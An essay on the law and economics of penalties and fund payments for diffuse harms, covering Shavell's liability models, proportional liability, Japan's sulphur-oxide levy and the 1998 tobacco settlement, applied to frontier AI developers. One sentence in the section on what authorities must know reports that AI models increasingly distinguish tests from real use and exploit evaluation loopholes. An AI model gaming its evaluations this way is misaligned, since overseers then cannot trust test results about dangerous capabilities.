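# Penalties and fund payments for harms that cannot be traced to identified victims

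## Why ordinary damages fail when nobody can show who was hurt

Tort law governs when people and firms must pay for harm they cause to others, as when a driver hits a pedestrian or a factory poisons a well. To win this money, called damages, a claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant caused a particular injury. For some harms nobody can show that, so lawmakers and scholars have devised payments that need no identified victim. A fund payment is money a firm must pay to a public or pooled fund because of the harm or risk it creates. A civil penalty is money a firm owes the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Governments have used such payments for air pollution and tobacco, and legislators have begun to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

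Courts use two main rules to decide who pays ordinary damages. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The legal economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), describes negligence as the dominant rule and says strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

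Under either rule, damages compensate the victim and also deter, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Compensating victims through the courts is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time use up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Compensation and deterrence can also be separated. An injured person needs money and may not mind where it comes from, while a firm has a reason to fit a filter if it expects to pay for the harm, whoever receives the money.

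### What the firm has to expect

In Shavell's basic model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). This probability falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less than the last. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the right amount of care minimizes this sum.

Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm and has a 10% probability if a firm takes no precautions, so the expected harm is $100,000. Spending $20,000 on precautions cuts the probability to 6%, for a total expected cost of $80,000. Spending $50,000 cuts it only to 5%, which brings the total back up to $100,000. The firm should therefore spend $20,000. Under strict liability it will, because it pays for both its precautions and the harm, so its costs equal society's. Under negligence, a court gets the same result by setting the standard of care at $20,000,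 since a firm that spends that much owes nothing and a firm that spends less must pay the full damages if an accident happens.

In that calculation, the firm takes the right care if it expects to pay h, whether the money goes to a victim, a fund or the treasury. Shavell notes in a footnote that paying the state has one advantage, because victims who bear their own losses stay careful too. The amount the firm pays can also differ from the amount the victim receives. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so a defendant pays little for the death of a child, whose earnings lie far in the future. Shavell suggests adding a fine to the damages, which would raise the firm's total payment to the true size of the harm without changing the family's award.

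Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect how often a firm carries on a risky activity. In the example, a careful firm still has a 6% chance of causing an accident. Under negligence it pays nothing for that remaining risk, so it has no reason to consider cutting back the activity or stopping it. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for the harm even when it was careful.

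### Four ways the link to a victim breaks

The model works only if the firm expects to pay. One reason it may not is that the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue. In an example of Shavell's, an accident does harm of 100 and is certain to happen unless the firm spends 1 on a precaution, which would cut the probability to 1%. A lawsuit costs the victim 200. The firm knows that no sensible victim would spend 200 to recover 100, so it skips the precaution and the accident happens every time. If the threat of a suit had been real, the firm would have taken the precaution, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would have been 4.

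AI-assisted fraud fits this pattern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, finds that the misuse of AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Someone who loses $300 to a scammer using a chatbot has no practical claim against the company that trained the model, even if a cheap safeguard would have stopped thousands of such scams.

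Delay has a similar effect. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996), the Harvard law professor David Rosenberg wrote that cancers from toxic substances usually cannot appear until at least one or two decades after exposure, and that the person may then remain vulnerable for life. By then memories have faded and the firm may have closed. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI capabilities grow fast while evidence on the risks emerges slowly, and they count risks to human autonomy among the systemic ones. Suppose that relying on chatbots throughout school weakens people's judgement. A thirty-year-old could not show what she would otherwise have been able to do, or which of a dozen long-retired models was responsible.

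Ordinary damages can also fail when a harm has several possible causes. Most of the literature on AI liability is about these harms, and the hard case is AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which chain of tools an agent will choose to carry out a vague instruction. Courts usually require that the harm was foreseeable, so both can argue that they could not have foreseen it. One answer is to ask about foreseeability in general terms, since everyone can foresee that such systems will sometimes go wrong. Shavell gives a good reason to do this. Any accident described in enough detail has a probability close to zero, so nobody would ever be liable if the details had to be foreseeable. But *Acting with AI* is right that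 this establishes only that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide the fault between the developer and the user. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also considers the firms in between, and proposes that when someone downstream removes a model's safety guardrails, liability should move from the developer towards whoever deployed or used the model. That seems fair, but a claimant would have to find out who changed what, and the companies hold the records.

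Finally, a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it would owe. In another of Shavell's examples, a firm with $100,000 of assets runs a 1% risk of releasing pollution that would do $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000. But the firm can lose at most its $100,000, so it acts as if the expected harm were $1,000 and refuses a $5,000 precaution that would remove the risk. Insurance is a weak remedy, because a firm that buys full cover pays premiums for losses that would otherwise fall on others. A charge levied in advance works better, because the firm can pay the expected harm of $10,000 even though it could not pay $1 million after a release.

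Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to frontier AI models released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. If an attack with such a weapon killed a million people, and a court valued each life at an assumed $10 million, damages would come to $10 trillion. The risk is uninsurable because no firm or insurer could pay that much.

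The usual legal reforms solve only part of this problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that scholars increasingly agree that strict liability and fault-based liability both fit AI harms badly. It interprets the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, and an AI Liability Directive that the EU proposed but never adopted, as attempts to help claimants who lack evidence. Easier proof would help a claimant who faces several possible culprits, but it would not help the victim of a $300 fraud, who would still not sue, or the victims of a bankrupt firm.

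### The causation threshold, with numbers

When the cause of an injury is uncertain, courts normally apply a causation threshold, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the probability is above 50%, the defendant pays for the whole harm, and otherwise it pays nothing. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, examines how this rule affects incentives.

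In a hypothetical region, 10,000 people would develop a certain cancer even without the local chemical plant. The plant's emissions cause additional cases, and no medical test can tell them from the others. Every patient therefore has the same probability of being one of the plant's victims, equal to the number of cases the plant caused divided by the total.

| | Plant adds 1,000 cancers | Plant adds 12,000 cancers |
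|---|---|---|
| All cancers in the region | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| Probability that the plant caused any given one | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| Damages under the causation threshold | none | for 22,000 cancers |
| Damages under proportional liability | equal to 1,000 cancers | equal to 12,000 cancers |

If a plant causes 1,000 cancers on top of 10,000 that would have occurred anyway, the probability that it caused any given patient's cancer is about 9%, well below the more than 50% needed to win in court. All 11,000 patients lose, and the plant pays nothing for the 1,000 cancers it is known to have caused. If it causes 12,000 extra cancers, the probability rises above 50%, so all 22,000 patients win and the plant pays for nearly twice the harm it did.

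The incentives are even stranger near the threshold. A plant that causes 12,000 cancers could cut its emissions until it caused 10,000. The probability would then be exactly 50%, so every claim would fail, and the plant would avoid damages for 22,000 cancers by preventing 2,000. It would be willing to spend far too much on that reduction and nothing on the next one. In a smaller example from Shavell, a precaution prevents expected losses of 240 but saves the firm 330 in liability.

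Overcharging is mostly a problem under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm can avoid the excess by taking due care, as it should, but undercharging remains a problem. In Shavell's example, a precaution costs 18 and prevents expected harm of 20, so the firm ought to take it. But half of the accidents the firm causes look as if they might have had a natural cause, and the threshold defeats those claims. The firm skips the precaution because it expects to pay only 15 if it is careless.

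Proportional liability removes the distortion by making the firm pay a share of each loss equal to the probability that it caused that loss. If p is the probability that the firm causes an accident and c is the probability that something else does, the firm's share is q = p/(c + p). Accidents of either kind happen with probability c + p, and the firm pays qh for each one, where h is the harm per accident. Its expected payment is therefore (c + p)qh = ph, which equals the harm it can expect to cause. In the cancer example, the plant pays 9.1% of 11,000 claims or 54.5% of 22,000 claims, and in each case the total equals the harm it caused.

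Courts have occasionally held companies liable without proof of which one caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where the claimants could not tell which company had made the drug that injured them, a California court charged manufacturers according to their share of the market. Under the ordinary rule, a company with 40% of such a market would escape liability every time, because the chance that it caused any given injury would be below 50%. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, reports that this pattern has been called "recurring misses".

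One defence of the threshold, which Ben-Shahar credits to the legal scholar David Kaye, is that it leads to smaller errors on average. Suppose the harm is $100 and the probability that the defendant caused it is 40%. If the court awards nothing, it is wrong by $100 in 40% of such cases, an average error of $40. If it awards $40, it is wrong by $60 when the defendant caused the harm and by $40 when the defendant did not, an average error of $48. The arithmetic is correct, but Shavell replies that people care about being poisoned and about being compensated, and hardly at all about errors as such. He adds that a court that minimises error will let every manufacturer of a carcinogen escape liability so long as none has more than half of the market. This reply seems to me decisive for deterrence but less so for fairness, which comes up again below.

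The practical objections are stronger. Proportional liability encourages claimants to bring suits they otherwise would not, brings in more defendants, and gives the parties a reason to dispute the exact probability, when previously it mattered only whether it exceeded 50%. Shavell saw its appeal mainly in environmental and health risks, where there is much doubt about the cause, and did not recommend it for every case. He thought there was little real doubt about the cause of an ordinary accident. Market shares are also a rough measure of each firm's own risk. Where courts rely on them, a company that makes its product safer bears the whole cost of the improvement but shares the savings with its competitors.

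The court also has to know p. Epidemiologists can estimate how many extra cancers a chemical causes in an exposed population. No comparable estimate exists for AI-assisted fraud, so a court that wanted to charge a developer its proper share would have very little evidence for calculating it.

### Paying for exposure

Proportional liability still applies only after somebody falls ill. Rosenberg examines claims in which people sue because a firm wrongfully exposed them to a risk, whether or not any harm has followed. Some American courts had recognised such claims by the time he wrote, and others had refused them. He sorts the claims by what the plaintiffs seek. Some plaintiffs seek the expected value of the future harm, in effect the premium on an insurance policy against it. Others seek the cost of measures to reduce the harm, such as medical check-ups or the removal of asbestos. Others seek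 damages for the distress of living with the risk.

His main argument for them is deterrence. A firm that must pay at the time of exposure cannot rely on decades of delay, or on shutting down before the first diagnosis, to avoid paying. He notes that insurance-type claims are most useful when early victims' claims could exhaust the firm's assets before later victims fall ill.

Although he favours these damages, he says frankly that they work badly as compensation. Nearly everyone exposed can claim for check-ups or distress, so the awards don't spread the loss. When the exposed people are the firm's own customers or workers, they fund their own awards through higher prices or lower wages, and get the money back minus the lawyers' fees. To show how large those fees can be, he cites a study of asbestos litigation in which defendants and insurers spent $2.71 for every dollar that reached a claimant.

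People would also seldom sue separately. Rosenberg imagines a drug that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $5 million loss, so each user has a claim worth $5,000. If a case takes 2,000 hours of legal work and has a 70% chance of success, no lawyer will take it. He therefore wants courts to combine the claims in compulsory class actions and to pay by a schedule of averages. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a $5,000 claim for distress, and ten of them will each later suffer an injury worth $1 million. The court could hold back the $5 million and add $500,000 to the award of each of the ten, instead of paying all 1,000 people now.

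Ben-Shahar presents arguments for and against having courts pay everyone exposed. People who never fall ill would get a windfall, while those who do would get only a fraction of their loss. Lawsuits may become more common, because nobody has to wait for an injury, or they may nearly stop, because each claim is so small. He also notes that some scholars, including Shavell, would leave the job to regulators. I see little difference between that view and Rosenberg's position. A compulsory proceeding that collects an average sum for each person exposed and saves it for those who fall ill is close to a levy with a fund attached, and an agency could run one without the lawsuit.

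### What the authority has to know

An agency in that position can charge the firm for the harm or risk it creates, or penalise it for skipping a precaution. The two designs differ mainly in the information they require.

An authority that charges for harm must estimate the harm, either the actual damage afterwards or the expected damage beforehand, but it does not need to know about precautions such as filters or safety tests. If the charge is right, the firm works out for itself which precautions are worth buying and how much of the activity to carry on. An authority that penalises a skipped precaution must know what care was due, which depends on what the precaution costs and how much risk it removes. Shavell counts it as a general advantage of charges that they require less information, and traces what happens when the authority sets the standard of care wrongly. If the standard is too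 low, firms meet it and do no more. If it is a little too high, they still meet it and waste some money, and if it is much too high, they ignore it and risk the penalty. The standard also leaves out any precautions the authority cannot observe.

Frontier AI weakens that advantage. A charge for risk requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. An authority that relied on tests instead could set the charge much too low, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. With a penalty, an inspector only has to check whether the company ran the required test. Someone must still judge the risk to decide that the test is worth requiring, but a rough judgement is enough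 to choose a sensible rule, whereas a charge needs a dollar figure.

The payment has to account for the chance that a firm will escape paying. If a firm does $1 million of harm but has to pay only one time in four, a payment of $1 million costs it $250,000 on average, and it will take too little care. The remedy is to divide the harm by the probability of payment. Dividing $1 million by one quarter gives a payment of $4 million, which costs the firm $1 million on average. Shavell regards this as the main sound reason for punitive damages, which are damages beyond those that compensate the claimant. In his view, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple of the harm, but a firm that does its harm in plain sight should not, because it would have to pay anyway.

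The same division by the probability of detection applies to civil penalties, but the starting figure can be the amount the firm saved. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping a safety test, and inspectors catch one in ten skipped tests. The penalty must exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of cheating would be $100,000, leaving the developer $1.9 million ahead on average.

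Multiplying the penalty to offset a low chance of detection is limited by what the company can pay, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Suppose a company worth $15 million saves $2 million by skipping the test, and inspectors catch one omission in ten. A $20 million penalty can take only the $15 million the company has, so its expected loss is $1.5 million. That is less than it saves, so it skips the test. Raising the penalty further would not change this, but catching more offenders would. If inspectors found one omission in five, a penalty just above $10 million would be enough to deter the company, and it could pay that amount.

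### The objection from corrective justice

Many legal philosophers think it is a mistake to treat damages as a kind of price, as the argument so far has done. On their view, called corrective justice, a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, and a payment to the state does not settle that debt. Proportional liability also looks bad on this view, because the defendant pays people it probably never harmed and pays its real victims only part of what it owes them.

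Shavell accepts the principle that nobody should be punished for a harm unless we are reasonably sure they caused it. But he argues that this principle is strongest in criminal law, weaker where the sanction is money that an insurer often pays, and weaker still where the defendant is a large firm. His argument makes the objection less serious, but it does not address who should get the money.

The philosopher David McCarthy gives a more direct reply. He holds that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. If so, the wrong is complete at the moment of exposure, and the person exposed is a victim whether or not she ever falls ill. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, by Handfield and Pisciotta, defends McCarthy's theory against objections that legal scholars had raised to similar ideas. Handfield and Pisciotta illustrate its appeal with a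 hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally irradiate, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she gets the cancer and she dies of it, no sum will make up for her death. Paying her now what she might have accepted in advance to bear the risk could come much closer to compensating her.

Another argument concerns luck. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards the same man, and only one of them hit him. Both had behaved equally badly, so it seems arbitrary that one should owe a great deal and the other nothing. Its proponents admit that this argument need not persuade someone who already accepts the traditional view.

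If the wrong is imposing a risk, it can be repaired in more than one way. A person who imposes a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 could pay $10 straight away. He could instead promise full compensation if the loss happens, which looks like ordinary tort law, or promise to pay in proportion to his share of the total risk if it happens, as under proportional liability. Handfield and Pisciotta add a hybrid that is effectively a fund payment. Everyone who imposes a risk owes a contribution equal to the expected harm, and the money goes to the people who get hurt. In their example, ten drivers each impose on every other driver a 5% risk of a $200 injury. Each driver is liable for nine contributions of $10, which fall due only if somebody is injured, and an injured driver is entitled to the full $200.

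Handfield and Pisciotta claim only that this theory fits negligence law well enough to guide reform, not that it explains existing law better than its rivals. They also concede that it is often extremely hard to find out how much risk each party imposed. So the lack of information is a problem for the moral argument for charging by risk, as it is for the economic one.

Rosenberg instead asks which system people would choose before they knew whether they would be among the unlucky ones. He concludes that they would choose compulsory collective proceedings, because these deter more and waste less. I doubt this would persuade anyone who starts from corrective justice, which concerns what a victim is owed after the fact, whatever she might have agreed to beforehand.

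The objection applies to some schemes more than others. A civil penalty for skipping a test is not meant as compensation, and it does not affect an injured person's right to sue. The objection is stronger against fund payments, particularly where the law that creates the fund also takes away the right to sue. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* recommends pooled funds for AI harms as a complement to fault-based liability and opposes using them as a replacement. One of its models is the fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by an excise tax on every dose. That fund pays people who could not have proved their case. About 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

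## Japan's levy on sulphur emissions, 1973 to the present

Japan has a fund of this kind for air pollution. It grew out of events in Yokkaichi, a city whose industrial complex came into full operation around 1960. People living nearby soon complained of an obstructive lung disease that became known as Yokkaichi asthma. Yokkaichi City's *健康被害の補償と予防*, a history of the city's relief programme, says that health surveys suggested a possible link with air pollution. In May 1965 the city became the first in Japan to set up a medical board to certify patients for relief.

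In 1972 a court held several of the city's companies jointly responsible. A press report of the time, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, said that earlier Japanese pollution cases had each involved only one company, and predicted many similar suits. But a court would have had to examine the chimneys and patients in each industrial town separately. *(独)環境再生保全機構の賦課金徴収業務について*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says these claims are handled through a public scheme instead because it is hard to prove what caused any one person's illness, and because the polluters are numerous and often unidentified.

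Japan enacted the Pollution-Related Health Damage Compensation Law in October 1973, and it took full effect in September 1974. The law covers diseases from air pollution and, under separate rules, from water pollution. The levy on sulphur oxides, the gases that form when sulphur in oil or coal burns, pays for the air pollution part.

### Who qualified

The government first designated areas where the air was heavily polluted and respiratory illness was common. According to Matsuno and Ueta's *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan*, a patient then had to show that she had lived or worked in a designated area for a minimum period and that she had chronic bronchitis, bronchial asthma, asthmatic bronchitis, emphysema or their after-effects. If she met both conditions, the law presumed that air pollution had caused her illness. She didn't have to name a factory, and no factory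 could defend itself by arguing that its smoke hadn't reached her.

According to *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (2011), a council of medical, legal and other experts examined each applicant. Certified patients receive benefits on a fixed scale. The scheme pays their medical costs, an allowance for expenses such as travel to hospital, and disability compensation that depends on how ill they are. Carers of sick children under 15 get an allowance. If a patient dies of the disease, the scheme pays for the funeral and compensates the family.

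Because asthma also occurs in clean air, the presumption makes polluters pay for some certified patients who would have fallen ill anyway. It also excludes people with the same disease who lived just outside the boundary, including some whom pollution did make ill. Proportional liability would have avoided the overcharge by paying every patient a fraction of the loss. The Japanese law instead pays the full scheduled benefit to every certified patient inside the boundary, which is much simpler to administer and gives sick people enough to live on.

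### How the levy worked

Factories and other fixed sources pay 80% of the cost of benefits, and motor vehicles pay 20%. Vehicles mainly emit nitrogen oxides, and nobody could measure how much of the illness came from those and how much from sulphur oxides. The government's advisory council on pollution therefore made the rough assumption that equal quantities of the two were equally harmful, and divided the bill by estimated emissions. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *公害健康被害の補償等に関する法律における平成30年度以降の自動車に係る費用負担のあり方について* (2017), reprints the council's opinions on how to collect the vehicles' share. Billing each car owner would have cost too much, and billing manufacturers would have missed the older, dirtier cars already on the road. The government instead diverts part of an existing tax on vehicle weight, on the grounds that heavier vehicles tend to pollute more.

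The factories' share comes from the levy. Between 8,000 and 9,000 installations paid it each year, all of them above a minimum size. Officials worked backwards from the bill:

levy rate for year t = expected compensation in year t ÷ national sulphur oxide emissions in year t − 1

Before each fiscal year, the Environment Agency used past data to forecast the coming year's benefits, and large emitters reported how much they had emitted in the previous calendar year. The basic rate per cubic metre of gas was the forecast benefits divided by the reported emissions. Firms therefore paid for the previous year's emissions at a rate they had not known when they emitted the gas.

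The agency adjusted the rate by location. It wanted firms in designated areas to pay at least half of the total, so it set their average rate at nine times the rate elsewhere. At that ratio, they would pay half if they accounted for a tenth of national emissions. But they cut their emissions faster than firms elsewhere and the agency never changed the ratio, so from fiscal 1979 they paid less than half, and later about a third. Rates also differed between designated areas, because some had many more patients per unit of emissions than others.

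By 1987 these rates were very high by international standards, as figures that Matsuno and Ueta collected show.

| Charge on sulphur | Yen per kilogram of sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|
| Japan, designated areas (1987) | 741–1,877 |
| Japan, elsewhere (1987) | 110 |
| Sweden, sulphur tax (1991) | 339 |
| Norway, sulphur tax (1988) | 299 |
| United States, average permit price (1994) | 17 |
| France, emissions surcharge (1985–90) | 3–4 |

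In the most expensive designated area, a factory owed almost ¥1.9 million for each tonne it had emitted.

### Why the rate rose as the air got cleaner

Suppose the factories have to pay ¥60 billion and emitted 600 million cubic metres of sulphur oxides last year. The average rate is ¥100 per cubic metre. If they halve their emissions and the bill stays the same, the rate doubles to ¥200. If the bill instead grows to ¥75 billion, the rate rises to ¥250.

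Sulphur emissions in Japan fell from the early 1970s, but people with emphysema or chronic bronchitis did not recover as the air became cleaner, and the scheme continued to pay them. More people also applied as the scheme became better known. The factories still operating had to pay for illness caused by earlier emissions, including those from plants that had since closed.

Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the harm done by one more unit of pollution, known as a Pigouvian tax. The Japanese levy instead charged the average harm per unit, which can be much lower or higher. Suppose the harm from this year's emissions equals the square of the quantity emitted. Ten units do harm of 100, or 10 per unit on average, but an eleventh would raise the total to 121, adding 21. A levy of 10 is therefore too low. If the levy must also cover harm of 200 to people who fell ill in earlier years,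 it rises to 300 divided by 10, or 30, which is too high. Matsuno and Ueta think the Japanese levy may well have ended up above the Pigouvian level in this way. They point out that by 1980 almost every monitoring station met the national standard for sulphur oxides, while the charge kept rising.

Overcharging current emitters is unfair to them, but it gives each one a strong reason to cut emissions. If the bill is B and total emissions are E, a firm that emits e pays Be/E. Cutting one unit saves it roughly (B/E)(1 − e/E), which is nearly the full rate of B/E when thousands of firms share the bill. The firms as a group save nothing that year, because the bill stays the same and whatever one firm saves by cutting is added to the others' shares.

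### Whether the levy reduced emissions

Japan's sulphur emissions fell a long way, but the levy was only one of several possible causes. From 1968, national rules limited emissions from each chimney, and from 1974 the government also limited total emissions from each large plant in the most polluted areas. Local governments negotiated stricter agreements with big companies, which complied even though the agreements were not legally binding. Two oil crises also led industry to use less oil.

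Researchers have disagreed about how much the levy reduced emissions. Matsuno and Ueta review four earlier studies. Horiuchi found that removing sulphur at three power stations cost more on average than the levy, and concluded that regulation had forced the stations to remove it. Tsukatani thought the levy was too small a part of production costs to matter. But Imura found that emissions fell faster in areas with higher levy rates, and Weizsäcker claimed that the levy was so high that power stations always emitted less than the law allowed. These studies do not settle the question. Horiuchi looked only at scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas, and ignored the option of buying cleaner fuel. Imura did not account for the local agreements, which could have produced the same pattern.

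A better test is to compare the levy with the cost of removing one more unit of sulphur, because a profit-seeking firm will keep cutting emissions as long as that costs less than paying the levy. Matsuno and Ueta did this for power stations in Osaka Prefecture. At Sakaikou, the largest station in the area, burning the dirtiest oil would have released 18.9 cubic metres of sulphur oxides per kilolitre of fuel. In 1975 the levy alone would have made it worthwhile to cut emissions to about 15. The station cut them to 0.95, just below the limit of about 1.0 in the power company's agreement with the prefecture, so the levy does not explain the final level.

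By 1980 the levy was higher, but natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur, had become the station's cheapest fuel. The station would have burned as much gas as its contracts allowed even without a levy or an agreement. At three oil-fired stations in the same designated area, it still cost more to cut emissions further than to pay the levy.

The evidence that the levy worked was stronger for smaller sites. The Sanpou station had 8% of Sakaikou's capacity and faced looser limits. By 1983 the price gap between cleaner and dirtier oil had narrowed, and the station emitted 0.76 cubic metres per kilolitre although its agreement allowed about 1.3. The levy may explain why it went further than it had to. Small and medium-sized businesses around Osaka City also had a financial reason to switch to cleaner fuel by 1980, though not in 1975.

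The levy probably reduced emissions somewhat at smaller plants, but regulation and fuel prices accounted for most of the reduction at the large power stations. The evidence comes from one prefecture, which had the highest levy rates in Japan and some of the country's strictest rules. Matsuno and Ueta expect the levy to have mattered more where the rules were weaker, but they did not test this.

### Closing the scheme to new patients

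The government ended every air pollution designation on 1 March 1988. No new patients could be certified after that, but existing patients kept their benefits. The advisory council had recommended the change in October 1986, along with more work to prevent air pollution. Sulphur levels were by then within the national standard almost everywhere, which made it hard to keep presuming that sulphur from factories was making people ill.

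Nitrogen oxides were a reason to hesitate over the change. The council itself had observed in 1977 that they were staying roughly level while sulphur oxides fell, and the factory levy had never covered them. People who fell ill beside busy roads after 1988 had the strongest grounds for objecting, because they could no longer rely on the presumption and would have had to prove that pollution caused their illness.

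Closing the scheme also raised the question of who should go on paying, because if no area was polluted enough to cause disease, no current emitter was responsible for any patient. The government decided to base the levy partly on past emissions. The Japan LP Gas Association's *汚染負荷量賦課金*, a trade guide to the levy, gives the present formula. A firm pays one rate on its total emissions from 1982 to 1986 and another on its emissions last year, and only firms that had smoke-emitting equipment before April 1987 are liable. Switching to cleaner fuel reduces only the second part. Vermont and New York have since passed laws that charge fossil fuel companies according to their share of past emissions.

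No such record existed for cars. The council accepted in 1986 that the government could not trace the motorists of earlier years, since people kept a new car for only about five years on average. It decided that present owners, as a group, would have to pay in their place. The 20% share continues.

About 34,000 certified patients were still alive in March 2017, according to *公害健康被害の補償等に関する法律の一部を改正する法律の概要*, the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's summary of the bill that extended the vehicle tax arrangement from 2018. In fiscal 2016 the scheme paid ¥39.4 billion in benefits, or roughly ¥1.2 million for each surviving patient. Half of the total went to disability compensation and a third to medical care. The cost falls as patients die. The ministry put it at about ¥69.6 billion for fiscal 2002, of which factories paid ¥55.7 billion.

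Factories owed only ¥24.4 billion in fiscal 2023, according to *中期目標管理法人 年度評価 評価の概要様式*, a review by Japan's Ministry of the Environment of the agency that collects the levy. Of the 8,130 firms liable that year, all but 21 filed a return, and those that filed paid 99.98% of what they declared. The firms report their own emissions, and the agency checks the returns and inspects a few sites. Its contract with the company that handles much of the collection costs ¥430 million over five years. That excludes the work of local governments, which pay the benefits, but is tiny compared with the cost of the asbestos litigation that Rosenberg described. The agency expects sulphur emissions to fall further as Japan moves away from fossil fuels, which would continue to shrink the base for the current part of the levy.

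### Charging every polluter for the whole excess

Japan could divide the bill by emissions because it knew roughly how much each factory emitted. Sometimes an authority can measure the total pollution in a river but not how much each plant put there. For such cases, Cooter and Porat (2005) propose in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* that the authority set a target for total harm and, if actual harm exceeds it, charge every polluter for the entire excess.

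Suppose the target is $10 million and two plants together cause $14 million of harm. Each plant pays the full $4 million excess, so the authority collects $8 million. The double charge is deliberate, because if either plant causes another $1 million of harm, its own bill rises by $1 million, even though nobody can tell which plant was responsible. If the plants split the excess equally, each would pay only $500,000 for an extra $1 million of harm it caused, or $200,000 if there were five plants, and would take too little care.

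Once harm falls to the target, nobody pays anything. Cooter and Porat rely on this to answer the complaint that the rule punishes firms for what others do. If every firm responds sensibly and the authority has set the right target, no firm ever pays. This answer is weaker when someone makes a mistake. Suppose five factories each cause harm of 100, which is the right amount, but the authority sets the target at 400 instead of 500. Each factory then owes 100, or 500 between them, although none has done anything wrong. Together they could avoid the whole charge by cutting 100 units of harm that were not worth cutting. A factory close to bankruptcy is another problem, because it may not bother to cut its pollution, and every other factory is then charged for the excess it causes.

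The authority must be able to measure total harm and work out the right target, and there must not be too many polluters. Cooter and Porat suggest the rule for two fish-farming companies in the Gulf of Eilat, where coral was dying, and for eight industrial plants on Israel's Kishon River. Florida has used a milder version. A tax on farmland near the Everglades was due to rise in stages from $24.89 to $35 an acre, but farmers could avoid the increases if phosphorus pollution across the whole basin fell by more than 25%.

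The rule would have suited Japan badly because each of the more than 8,000 installations that paid the levy would have owed the whole national excess. A target for current harm also does nothing for people already ill. If the two plants in the earlier example meet their target, they still cause $10 million of harm, and the rule raises no money to compensate for it. Cooter and Porat's aim is deterrence, so they would let any payments go to either the state or the victims. The Japanese levy has to cover the factories' share of every certified patient's benefits, however low emissions fall. The law removed the need to prove which factory had made a patient ill, but the money still goes to individual patients and their families.

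## The US tobacco settlement of 1998

Smokers had sued cigarette companies for decades, but *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) reports that the industry had never paid out on an individual smoker's claim before 1998. In the mid-1990s, Mississippi and then other states sued the manufacturers for what the states themselves had spent on smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states kept the money they received.

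The companies' usual defence was that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them, which was much less persuasive against a state that had only paid the bills. It was also hard to prove that smoking had caused a patient's illness when many non-smokers get the same disease, as with heart disease. A state could avoid this problem by comparing groups. Suppose it covers 100,000 smokers whose care costs $3,000 a year on average, while otherwise similar non-smokers cost $2,500. Smoking then costs the state $500 × 100,000, or $50 million a year. The state paid for all the patients, so it doesn't need to know which ones account for the $50 million. Claims brought patient by patient could fail the causation threshold, because nobody can identify those patients and smoking explains only a sixth of the average bill.

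These statistics measure the cost of smoking, but the states accused the companies of deceiving the public about smoking. If a fifth of those smokers smoked only because of the deception, the deception cost the state about $10 million. Viscusi and Hersch criticise the states for claiming the full cost, as if nobody would have smoked had the companies been honest.

Critics also object that the states ignored the money that smoking saves. Viscusi estimated that each pack sold in 1995 added $0.58 to the nation's medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and $0.24 in nursing home care, because smokers die younger. Including some smaller items, he estimated a net saving of $0.32 a pack. Mississippi's lawyers called this argument "ghoulish" before the companies had made it. The estimate may be right as accounting, but it would be a bad basis for deterrence, because a company would owe less the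 sooner its customers died. The courts never settled the matter because no state's case reached a verdict.

### What the companies agreed to

In June 1997 the largest tobacco companies and most state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that would also have protected the industry from some future lawsuits. The settlement needed legislation, but the bill failed in the Senate a year later. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 states and six other jurisdictions signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four biggest manufacturers: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. About 40 smaller companies have joined since, according to *Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking foundation.

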